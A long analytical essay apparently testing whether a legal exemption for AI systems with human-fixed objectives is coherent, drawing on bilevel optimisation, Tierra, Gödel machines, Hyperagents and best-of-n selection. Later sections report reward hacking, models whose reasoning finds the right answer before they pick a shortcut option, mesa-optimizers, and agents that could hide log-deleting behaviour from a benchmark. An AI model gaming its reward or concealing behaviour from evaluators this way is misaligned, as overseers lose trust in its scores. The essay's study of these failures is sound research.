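Adding a level is easy. In Chandra and colleagues' code, an optimiser takes another optimiser as an argument, so one more level means one more nested call. The three-level example fails at level 2 because the outer search sets the validation target. Suppose the developer inserts a new process just above training. It runs the training from five starting points and keeps the result that minimises (w − 3)². The training loss has only one minimum, so all five runs end at the same weight and the choice between them makes no difference. But the new process is now level 2, and a person wrote its objective. The validation search moves up to level 3, and the stack now passes, although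 it still returns w = 1.25.

Counting levels from the top is no more reliable. If a system rewrites its own ranking metric, its developer can run the whole system twice and keep the run that scores higher on a human-chosen benchmark. That benchmark is then the new top-level objective, even though the system still rewrites its own metric.

One might reply that the inserted process isn't really a level. Miconi (2021) addresses this objection in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*. He concedes that a programmer's choice to implement something as a loop is often arbitrary, and proposes counting a loop as a learning loop only if each pass acquires new, unpredictable information, stores it, and exploits it within that same pass. One loop is "meta" to another if what it learns should improve the other's learning. The process that chooses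 between the five pointless training runs doesn't qualify, since it learns nothing useful.

Miconi also has some evidence, though only from tiny networks on very simple tasks, that levels are more than a way of describing a system. He evolved neural networks with three nested kinds of learning: evolution over generations, changes to connections over a lifetime of 400 trials, and memory within a single trial. When he switched off the middle level, the changes to connections, the networks failed even on the tasks they had evolved on, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. Allowing those changes among just ten neurons restored much of the learning.

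His definition deals with decorative loops, but a developer can add a working one. A tuner that adjusts the step size during training learns something and uses it immediately, so it probably counts as a loop under his definition. The result of a rule based on counting loops would then depend on whether an engineer had added such a tuner.

Removing levels takes some algebra. A standard method replaces the inner search with the condition that its solution has to satisfy, namely that the slope of the inner loss is zero. *A Globally Convergent Gradient-based Bilevel Hyperparameter Optimization Method* (2022) gives the form for hyperparameter search: choose the settings and the weights together to minimise the outer loss, subject to the slope of the training loss being zero. For the sweep over λ with a target of 1.25, this becomes

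> Choose λ and w to minimise (w − 1.25)², subject to (w − 2) + λw = 0.

The training loss has disappeared as an objective and survives only as a constraint. The three-level example, where the outer search controls a and the validation target is 1 + 0.5a, reduces in the same way:

> Choose a, λ and w to minimise (w − 1.25)², subject to (1 + λ)w = 2 and w = 1 + 0.5a.

The answer is the same as before, but there is now only one objective, and a human wrote it. The stack therefore passes the test even if the test requires humans to set the objective at every level.

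The usual condition for this method, given in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), is that the inner problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and sufficiently regular. Some real tuning problems meet this condition. *A Fast Smoothing Newton Method for Bilevel Hyperparameter Optimization for SVC* (2023) tunes a kind of classifier whose training problems each have a unique solution, and the one-level version is exactly equivalent. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition, because the slope can be zero at a point far from the best. Another formulation requires the training loss to equal the lowest value achievable for the given settings. *A Surrogate Value Function Formulation for Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that this formulation is equivalent even without convexity, but that the lowest-value function is hard to analyse. Nobody is likely to train a large language model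 this way, but a rule about level numbers has to be applied to some description of the search, and the developer usually writes that description.

Some researchers remove levels in software too. *Eliminating Meta Optimization* describes a method that lets a network modify itself and runs the better-performing versions more often. Learning and learning-to-learn happen inside the same network, so there are no separate levels to count.

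### Naming a level by its function

The fix is to identify a level by what it does. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) already classify components this way in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. A prompt that explains how to carry out a task is part of the agent's policy, while a prompt that governs which updates the agent receives is part of how it learns, even if both are in the same folder. A law could similarly refer to "the rule that determines whether a changed system replaces the one that changed it".

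This wording still works against the tricks with level numbers. Adding an unnecessary loop beneath the rule doesn't move the rule. Wrapping the system in an outer comparison doesn't help the developer either, because each takeover inside the wrapper still follows the old rule. However someone writes the equations, something has to decide when a new version goes into use. The new wording does make inspection harder. Pu and colleagues point out that one prompt or module can play more than one role, and an inspector would have to trace its effects in each.

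A larger problem is that the repaired test is stable without tracking recursion. Pu and colleagues describe three variants of a coding agent that has a habit of submitting untested patches:

- One variant rewrites its own instructions so that it runs tests before submitting.
- Another rewrites the prompt that selects its training examples, so that it learns more from corrected mistakes.
- The last rewrites the procedure that revises that selection prompt, replacing a simple adjustment with a search over several candidate rules.

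In all three variants, the task objective, acceptance criteria and resource budget are set externally and stay fixed. Only the last meets Pu and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement. Checking for a fixed objective at the acceptance rule, or at any level above it, produces the same result for all three.

This argument rests on a definition that a legislature needn't adopt. But it does mean that a drafter who wants to cover the last variant and exempt the others will have to regulate which parts of the system may change. Another option is to say that the test was never about recursion.

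### "External" as "the searcher cannot alter it"

The best defence of the test takes up that option. Luo and colleagues describe a formal framework, Generalized Agent Iteration, which distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary policy improvement by whether the improvement mechanism is inside the agent. Whether the agent's goals can drift is a separate question, which depends on whether the standard of evaluation is grounded outside the agent. A defender can say that the fixed-objective test checks for drift. On this view, an objective is "external" if the system doing the searching cannot alter it, and it doesn't much matter who wrote it.

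Reinforcement learning has long used the word this way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot may compute its reward on a chip inside its body, but the reward still counts as external because it defines the task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The robot may know exactly how the reward works, since the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge.

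One advantage of this reading is that, unlike the argument at the start of this section, it doesn't depend on a human having chosen the top measure. Another is that it can rule out some objectives. If an agent can edit the benchmark that ranks it, the benchmark isn't external, even if a human wrote the first version. Engineers can check part of this by looking at which files the agent has permission to write to.

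Fixing the objective also has a mathematical benefit. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) lists guarantees that people might want for a self-improving agent, such as a limit on how much it forgets or that a new policy is no worse than the old one. The proofs of these guarantees assume that things like the evaluator or the stream of tasks are fixed independently of the learner. If the learner can change them, the proof no longer applies, although the paper notes that its conclusion might still be true. This requirement may not restrict developers much at the moment, since *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) finds that automated research systems work best where the evaluation protocol and the criterion for success are already in place.

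It is difficult to decide what "the searcher" is, so the ambiguity about levels returns as an ambiguity about the boundary of the system. In the three-level example, no level can alter its own objective. If each level is a searcher, every objective is external to the process that pursues it, and the stack passes the test at all three levels, as does any other stack built the same way. If the searcher is the whole stack, it alters the training loss and the validation target, and the top measure is the only objective it can't alter.

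The textbook says that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, and sets an exercise about driving. The driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. The exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) treats the boundary as a subjective choice and develops an analysis whose guarantees hold wherever it is drawn. Ideally, a legal test would also give the same result wherever the boundary is drawn, but "not alterable by the searcher" clearly does not.

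The boundary is harder to draw in working systems. In CARE, an outside frontier model diagnoses the in-house model's failures. The designers keep the two separate because a model that diagnoses itself would reinforce its own errors. Replacing the outside model with a copy of the in-house one would remove most of that separation without changing the system's diagram. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that recursive improvement can run through a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. A boundary around any single model would leave out most of that system.

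A reasonable boundary would include every component that the search changes and everything those components can write to. The test would then require the acceptance rule to lie outside that boundary. The three-level example passes because nothing in it can change the 1.25. The Darwin Gödel Machine also passes, since its agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The Cambridge system fails if its evolving evaluators decide which agents survive. CARE is borderline because its loop can influence the next test, but only indirectly. This is a usable test for goal drift, but only because it specifies a level and a boundary, which the original wording did not.

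### Vague lines and empty conditions

Someone might object that this standard is too strict for a legal rule, since many useful words are vague. The word "tall" is useful even though no one knows the exact height at which a person becomes tall, because most people are clearly tall or clearly not.

But the sweep over λ clearly fails if the rule refers to the training loss and clearly passes if it refers to the ranking metric, so it isn't a borderline case. The unrepaired test is like a speed limit sign that reads "80" where some drivers think in miles and others in kilometres. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour is well over the limit or well under it, depending on the unit, and measuring its speed more carefully won't settle which. Once the rule specifies which level it refers to, some doubt about how much influence over a test counts as altering it does no great harm, just as a sign that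 gives the unit is still useful when speedometers are slightly inaccurate.

A regulator could also settle the level case by case, but a developer who faces criminal penalties needs to know before starting the run.

Another objection is that a condition everything satisfies does no harm if the rule has other conditions too. That is true only if the conditions are joined by "and". Suppose a rule exempts a search if humans fixed some objective *and* the search uses less than a certain amount of computing power. The computing limit then decides every case, and the condition about objectives has no effect. If the rule used "or" instead, it would exempt every search.

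The argument has the opposite effect in a prohibition. Early accounts of Representative Khanna's bill differ on whether it joins self-improvement and modified objectives with "and" or "or". If a developer can always point to a top objective that never changed, the clause about modifying objectives never applies. The bill would then ban nothing if it says "and", but it could still ban self-improvement if it says "or".

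A condition that every system can meet can still be useful as a documentation requirement. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to write down the top-level measure and who chose it, and an inspector could then check whether that measure was still in use.

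## Systems that appear to have no outermost metric

According to premise 3 of the argument, a human chose a stack's top measure if nothing in the stack set it. That held for the systems described so far, but some researchers have deliberately built systems with no target to aim at, and others have let a system rewrite the parts that judge it. Whether these are counterexamples depends on how much "a human chose it" has to mean:

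- **The score premise:** a human chose a number, the system computes it for each candidate, and candidates survive by scoring well.
- **The rule premise:** a human chose how the system decides which candidates survive, with or without a score.
- **The running premise:** a human started the process and lets it continue.

The score premise is the strongest because anyone who chose a score and made survival depend on it has also chosen a rule for what survives. The running premise is the weakest because it doesn't specify how the system selects what survives.

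### Selection without a target

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory. Ray began each run by placing one hand-written program of 80 instructions, designed only to copy itself, in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. The simulator flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so variants soon appear.

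Tierra has no fitness function. A variant's fate depends on how well it copies itself and on two parts of the operating system. The slicer gives each program a turn on the processor. The reaper deletes programs once the memory is about 80% full, always taking the one at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program usually moves up when one of its instructions fails.

Parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit made a program measure itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80. Its offspring lacked the copying routine but could reproduce by running a neighbour's. These parasites coexisted with the original program indefinitely, but died out quickly among certain 79-instruction programs that resisted them. How well a program reproduced therefore depended on its neighbours, and no fixed ranking of programs could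 have captured that. Ray wanted this result because he believed that organisms are not "free to invent their own fitness functions" if a simulator's designer sets the selection criteria.

*Creativity in Evolution* distinguishes between selection caused by a shortage of resources and selection by a standard the designer imposes. Under that distinction, even organisms that evolve by competing against each other usually have an imposed standard, because a researcher specified the game they play.

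Tierra is a counterexample to the score premise. It never computes a program's number of descendants to decide anything, though one could argue that this number is its real score. The reaper, which deletes programs, does track errors, but avoiding errors only postpones deletion.

The rule premise survives, because Ray wrote the slicer and the reaper. He also had a dial that influenced what evolved. The slicer can set the length of a turn in proportion to

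> (program size)ᵖ

At p = 1, program size makes no difference. Higher values favour large programs and lower values favour small ones. At p = 0, a 40-instruction program gets a turn of the same length as an 80-instruction program and needs roughly half as many turns to copy itself. Ray could therefore push evolution towards short programs without making shortness an objective.

Novelty search also does without a target, but it keeps a score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. In a maze, for example, a reward for getting closer to the exit can trap a robot in a dead end right beside it. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already seen. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that uses the method, gives the formula:

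> novelty of x = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

The experimenter chooses k and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. Suppose k is 2, a robot's behaviour is the point where it stops in a corridor, and earlier robots stopped at 1, 2 and 6 metres. A robot that stops at 9 metres is 3 metres from its nearest neighbour and 7 from the next, so it scores the average, 5. Once the record includes that stop and two more at 8 and 10 metres, another robot that stops at 9 scores only 0.5.

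In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search found robots that could solve the maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress, and it evolved two-legged walkers that traveled farther. They don't claim that novelty search always works better. For the fixed-objective test, the score premise holds because a human wrote the novelty formula and nothing in the search changes it. An inspector could read that formula in the configuration file but would learn little from it about which behaviors the system will reward next week.

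More recent open-ended systems have a less definite score. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports that researchers now use large pretrained models as stand-ins for human judgements of what is interesting. In such a system, a person may choose the model that produces the scores. The score premise then holds only if choosing that model counts as choosing the score.

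### A machine that can rewrite its own goal

The Gödel machine, described by Schmidhuber (2003) in *Gödel Machines*, is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that states its goal. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, which is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. A person supplies the utility function, which *2006* (2007), a history of AI, calls "arbitrary" and "user-defined".

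The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

> u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes the value of any better program that the searcher might find later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement if waiting is worth more. The left-hand side includes everything the new program would do, including its own rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore describes all the meta-levels as collapsing into one, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already covers its effect on later rewrites.

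The machine may replace u itself, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old u. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel and has 100 hours left. It can deliver ten parcels an hour but spends a tenth of its time calculating expected points, so it expects to deliver 900. If it pursued a simpler goal, such as keeping its van full, it would save most of that time and deliver 950. The robot may adopt the simpler goal if it can prove these figures. It could not adopt the goal of driving as far as possible if that would lead to only 300 deliveries.

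The proof also has to account for changes after the first. If the full-van goal would later lead the robot to adopt the long-distance goal, the lost deliveries would count against adopting the full-van goal. After the switch, the code might no longer mention points for parcels, but the human's original goal would still have determined which goals could replace it.

Schmidhuber also gives a looser version, which uses ≥ instead of >, so the machine may make any change that it can prove does no harm. It could then adopt a new goal that differs from the old one in ways that don't count under the old one, so this version protects only what the human remembered to put in u.

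If "external" means that the searcher cannot alter the objective, the Gödel machine's objective is not external, because its utility function u is in code that the machine can rewrite. Yet if its axioms are true and consistent, the machine would serve the goal a person gave it more reliably than any other system discussed here. In Tierra, the programs can't edit the slicer or the reaper, but nobody gave them a goal to serve. Checking write permissions can therefore mislead us about whether a system is still pursuing what a human wanted.

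The Gödel machine example has limited practical relevance because such a machine can make only the changes it can prove are improvements. Zhang and colleagues call such designs impractical in real-world settings. Working systems test their changes instead, but a test on a finite set of tasks does not guarantee that the system's later goals will serve the original one.

### Editing the procedure that makes improvements

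Schmidhuber returned to self-modification with Louis Kirsch in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. Their network changes all of its own weights, including those that determine how it makes further changes, and no outside algorithm proposes changes. Versions with a higher average reward get more running time.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried this on very small problems. Starting from random weights, a network learned to choose the better of two options after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Trial and error with random changes did just as well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying network learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. It improved faster than random changes did, which suggests that it was also getting better at modifying itself.

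They leave open whether the rule for sharing out running time is itself a minimal "meta optimizer", but what it is called makes little difference to the fixed-objective test. They removed the human-designed procedure for making changes and kept one for choosing among the results. The score premise holds because that remaining procedure relies on a reward that humans defined.

*Hyperagents* applies a similar idea to agents built on language models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written step tells each agent what to improve. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding another system to improve that step "merely shifts the issue upward", because the new system would also have a fixed design, and so would any system added to improve it. They instead combine the agent that does the task and the agent that improves it into a single program that can edit all of its own code. *Agentic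 Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with earlier prompt improvers, which ran on algorithms that researchers wrote and that didn't change as the agent learned.

The freedom to edit the improvement procedure seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences accepted papers and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then had the evolved agents produce graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the improvement procedure to measure how useful it was. Over 50 iterations, the evolved agents produced a grader with a median accuracy of 0.63, while the original agent's best grader stayed at 0. Transferring only the evolved improvement procedure gave a gain of 0.62, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10. The zero somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the original grader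 failed to give its answers in the required format and some of the gain came from fixing the format.

Even so, humans had fixed the objective. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model, the number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary" and list the objective as an example. This comes close to premise 3, except that a boundary can be fixed without anyone choosing it as a goal.

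In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule that selected which of them would produce offspring. The rule initially chose parents at random. In every run, the agents wrote rules that combined a parent's benchmark score with a bonus for having produced few offspring. The premise that the selection rule is fixed externally therefore fails here.

The score premise also fails, because the score affected reproduction only through the agents' own rule, and they could have written a rule that ignored it. Humans still defined the benchmark, and the system still scored every agent, so a developer could truthfully say that nobody had touched the metric, even though it no longer controlled which agents reproduced. The researchers did keep control of the benchmark and the final tests of the best agents.

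### Systems that invent their own tasks

Another way to reduce the human contribution is to let a system set its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming puzzles that it wrote itself. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of them from information about the others. Ordinary Python software runs the programs and checks the answers.

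The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing useful ones. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a valid puzzle is

> 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

A puzzle that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to puzzles the model can barely solve. As the model improves, a puzzle that once earned 0.875 may earn nothing. The standard therefore moves much as it does in novelty search, although the formula stays the same.

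Training on these puzzles raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Humans supplied the reward formulas, the Python checker, the three kinds of puzzle and the initial language model. The score premise holds, since the formulas are in the paper. Zhao and colleagues were motivated partly by a hypothetical future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and can learn little from human-written tasks. A system designed with that future in mind would still pass the fixed-objective test, just as a hyperparameter sweep does.

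### How much of the premise survives

| System | Candidates | What decides between them | Who chose it | Strongest premise that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Competition under the slicer and reaper | Ray | Rule |
| Novelty search | Robot controllers | Distance from earlier behaviour | The experimenter | Score |
| Gödel machine | Rewrites of its own code | Proof of higher utility | The user, until the machine replaces the utility function | Score, at the start |
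| Self-modifying network | Versions of the network | Average reward | The researchers | Score |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Agents | Benchmark score and number of offspring | The researchers | Score |
| Hyperagents, editable parent selection | Possible parents | A rule in the agents' code | The agents, after a random start | Running |
| Absolute Zero | Puzzles and answers | Reward formulas | The researchers | Score |

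None of these systems is a counterexample to the running premise, because somebody switched each of them on and could have switched it off. Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved in a real computer's machine code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. The premise could fail for such programs, because they could keep running after everyone wanted them to stop.

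Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that a human always chose a score. It is true of every system in the table only if deciding to leave a machine running counts as fixing its objective. By that standard, a company could let an AI rewrite its own goals and still claim the exemption.

If the law requires a human-chosen score that actually decides which candidates survive, some systems will fail the fixed-objective test, which its defenders might welcome. But one system that fails is Tierra, whose 80-instruction programs evolved on a 1990s laptop. The main hyperagent experiments and Absolute Zero pass, although they are much closer to what a ban on self-improvement is meant to cover. A developer who wanted open-ended evolution could also avoid failing by using novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley designed to produce an open-ended process without an artificial world like Tierra.

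Requiring only that a human choose the rule would include Tierra again and still exclude the hyperagents that rewrote their own parent selection. This criterion is more sensible, and developers who followed it would probably lose little performance at present. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, the agents scored 0.491 with the rules they wrote themselves and 0.532 with the researchers' hand-written rule, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

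## How much a fixed metric leaves open

A law could require humans to write the rule that decides whether a changed AI system replaces the old one. But the same rule can govern a system that chooses from a short list of settings or one that freely rewrites code, so it isn't enough for the law to specify which level humans control.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tried both arrangements using autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model tries to improve the training of a much smaller one. In one arrangement, each search method could vary 14 settings, such as the network's depth and several learning rates, within ranges the researchers chose. In the other, a language model could rewrite the training code. Both were scored by the small model's error in predicting held-out text,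 and every method had 24 hours of training time, at five minutes per trial.

Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite code, did no better than the best standard tuning tool. From a starting error of about 0.991, the tool reached 0.9768 on average and Claude reached 0.9770. Both searches also get the same classification under the fixed-objective test, even though an inspector could list in advance what the tuning tool might change but not what Claude might change in the code.

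### Five kinds of freedom

Searches differ most obviously in their number of candidates. A related difference is whether the candidates are settings or programs, since a program can contain anything, including another search. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a small example, in which a learner that fits curves to data may switch training methods or allow more complicated curves. Switching methods changes how the learner looks for a curve, while allowing more complicated curves changes which ones it can find.

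Searches also differ in whether they can change their own procedure. A tuning tool adjusts its guesses as scores come in, but its algorithm stays the same. Gödel Agent, at the other extreme, modifies its own code and is designed to search the entire space of agent designs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) argues that systems which cannot rewrite their improvement machinery explore a narrower space. If so, when a system can rewrite that machinery, the number of candidates counted before a run may be out of date by the end.

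Resources may be fixed or may grow, and it matters which ones the developer counts. The 24 hours that Ferreira and colleagues counted did not include the computing that the language models used to generate proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine had strict time limits and 80 iterations, but one run took about two weeks.

Finally, a fixed metric leaves open whether the system being improved helps produce the next version. In autoresearch, each score can inform the next proposal, but the small model never proposes anything. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a successful agent may write its own successors.

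| System | Candidates | Can the search change how it makes proposals? | Limit on resources | Can a winner make later proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, 14 settings | Settings within fixed ranges | No | 24 hours of training | No |
| Autoresearch, code editing | Training programs | No | 24 hours of training | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | Partly | 80 iterations | Yes |
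| Hyperagents, main experiments | Agents, including their improvement procedure | Yes | Fixed number of iterations | Yes |

Humans fixed the score in every row.

### Counting the candidates

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each answer can halve the number of remaining candidates, so picking one out of N takes log₂ N bits.

A grid of 5 values for each of 4 settings has 5⁴ = 625 candidates, so specifying one takes 9.3 bits. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a benchmark for architecture search, builds networks from a small unit with 4 nodes and a choice of 5 operations on each of the 6 connections between them. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures, or 13.9 bits. Some of these are the same architecture described differently, and *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) counts 6,466 distinct ones, or 12.7 bits. The same paper lists much larger spaces, including DARTS, which has 10¹⁸ architectures.

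A program of 10 kilobytes is a string of 80,000 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. 80,000 bits is an upper bound on the freedom in choosing a program, because most strings don't run and many that do behave identically.

Now suppose that candidates are chosen by their scores on 500 pass-or-fail tasks. For an image classifier, each task could be labeling one picture. The score can be any whole number from 0 to 500, so it has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits.

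| Search space | Candidates | Bits | Average candidates per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 values for each of 4 settings | 625 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | 13.9 | 31 |
| DARTS | 10¹⁸ | 60 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10-kilobyte programs | Up to 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Up to 80,000 | Up to 2⁷⁹'⁹⁹¹ |

The score alone could come close to identifying the winner in the grid, but it leaves the choice among programs almost entirely open. Even if only one string in 2⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ran, 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ working programs would still share 501 possible scores.

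A fixed metric leaves much open partly because a total score doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. Two agents can both score 250 out of 500 without having solved a single task in common, and there are about 2⁴⁹⁵ different sets of tasks that would produce that score. A developer who kept the full record of passes and failures would know much more about each agent, but still nothing about how it would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

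The averages in the table are a little misleading, because far fewer candidates may get the top score than a middling one. But a program that gets the top score nearly always has close variants that get it too. For example, if a winning program has room for another instruction, someone could add one that deletes its logs next January. A benchmark run in October would give both versions the same score.

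### How much selection a score applies

Keeping the best of N candidates applies about log₂ N bits of selection. The idea comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and comparing that count with the number of all possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the agent applied 2 bits, while achieving the best outcome would have taken 3.

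A one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits by the same method. *How to measure optimisation power* doubts that the definition is fully rigorous, because it is unclear what counts as a random try. This matters for program search, where trying random strings is very different from trying programs that a language model generates.

There is a more careful version for language models. If a developer samples n answers and keeps the best, the distribution of answers moves away from the model's usual distribution by at most

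> log n − (n − 1)/n

according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The logarithm is the natural one, so for n = 300 the limit is 4.7, or 6.8 when converted to bits, against 8.2 bits for log₂ 300. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds the formula close to the true value when n is small enough relative to the number of possible answers.

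In the autoresearch experiments, the best tuning tool averaged 317 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 302 when it edited code. Picking the best of that many trials applies 8.3 and 8.2 bits of selection, which is nearly the same amount, although the tool chose among settings and Claude chose among programs.

These figures are for unrelated trials, and a search that builds on its winners can apply more bits. Picking the best of 20 unrelated candidates applies 4.3 bits. A search that runs ten rounds, each time keeping the better of two candidates and building the next pair from it, also tests 20 candidates but can apply up to 10 bits. This is one reason it matters whether each round builds on the results of the last.

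Even so, a few hundred comparisons can supply only a tiny part of the information in an 80,000-bit program. The rest comes from the starting program and whatever proposes the edits. A person who fixes the score therefore has much less influence over the winning program than over the winning grid setting.

### Systems that pursue something else

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one way a fixed metric can leave behaviour open. Training searches for a network that scores well on the metric, which the paper calls the base objective. That network might itself run a search, for example by comparing possible plans, and would then have its own objective, the mesa-objective. Training keeps the mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote, because it led to good scores in the training environment.

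"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. If someone later puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

A network like this adds a level to the bottom of the stack, and that level appears in no configuration file. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to be more likely when training can reach a wider range of algorithms, and when the environment is more varied. They illustrate the second point with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, and it costs f(x) of them to build a network that can do x bits of optimizing for itself. Each situation then receives

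> (P − f(x))/N + x

As an invented example, suppose training has a budget of 1,000 bits of optimization (P), and producing a network that itself supplies x bits of optimization in each situation takes 10x bits of that budget (f(x)). With 5 kinds of situation, a network that does no optimizing of its own receives 200 bits per situation, while one that takes the whole budget to produce (x = 100) supplies only 100. With 50 kinds, the first network receives only 20 bits per situation and the second still supplies 100, so training does better by producing an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that this model makes many questionable simplifications.

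Their paper was theoretical and included no experiments. More recent work has tested a broader claim that a correct reward doesn't determine what a system learns to pursue. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics questions where option A was always correct. Each reward was accurate, but a model could get it by doing the mathematics or by choosing A every time.

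When the researchers shuffled the answers, many models kept choosing A. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose it 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% after training on shuffled answers. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A. According to an AI judge, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did so on about two thirds of the questions. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly learned the mathematics, so the same data and reward produced different policies in different models.

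In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes, rewarding each for reaching one object, such as a red cross. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, a choice the training reward did not cover. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, and a simple ranking of objects predicted which one they chose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents retrained to pursue a different object still valued features of the old one, so knowing only their current objective would not have been enough to identify all their preferences.

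Neither experiment looked for a search process inside the networks, and a model doesn't need one to choose A every time. So the experiments are weak evidence for mesa-optimizers, but better evidence against treating a fixed reward as a description of the system it produces, at least for small models and simple tasks.

### Higher scores without the improvement

A search can also raise the score without producing the improvement the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues reported that a self-modifying coding agent, set to reduce false claims by its language model, improved its score without solving the problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied systems that change their own models, memories, tools and workflows, and likewise found agents exploiting their reward after deployment.

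Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark may not capture everything people want from an agent, including safety, and that self-improvement could then widen the gap over successive generations. But they have evidence that much of the gain in coding ability was real. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered, while the original agent scored 14.2%. The gain was smaller when an agent evolved on Polyglot was tested on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5% against the original's 20.0%.

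Tests like these help because the search could not adapt to them. But they cover only what somebody thought to test. A coding benchmark, for example, would not reveal that an agent had become worse at respecting its permissions.

### Capping the size of the search

If a fixed score leaves too much open, a rule could also limit the system being scored. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for such a rule. They study agents that keep changing the family of models they can learn, and they measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. A family that can produce every pattern on a set of examples can fit them even if the labels are random, so a good fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything beyond those examples.

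They prove that general guarantees of learning survive self-modification if and only if there is an upper limit on the capacity of everything the agent can reach. Their proposed safeguard accepts a change only if it passes two gates:

- The error on validation data falls by more than a set margin.
- The new models belong to a family of limited capacity that somebody fixed before looking at the validation data.

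With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the lowest achievable error is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 changes.

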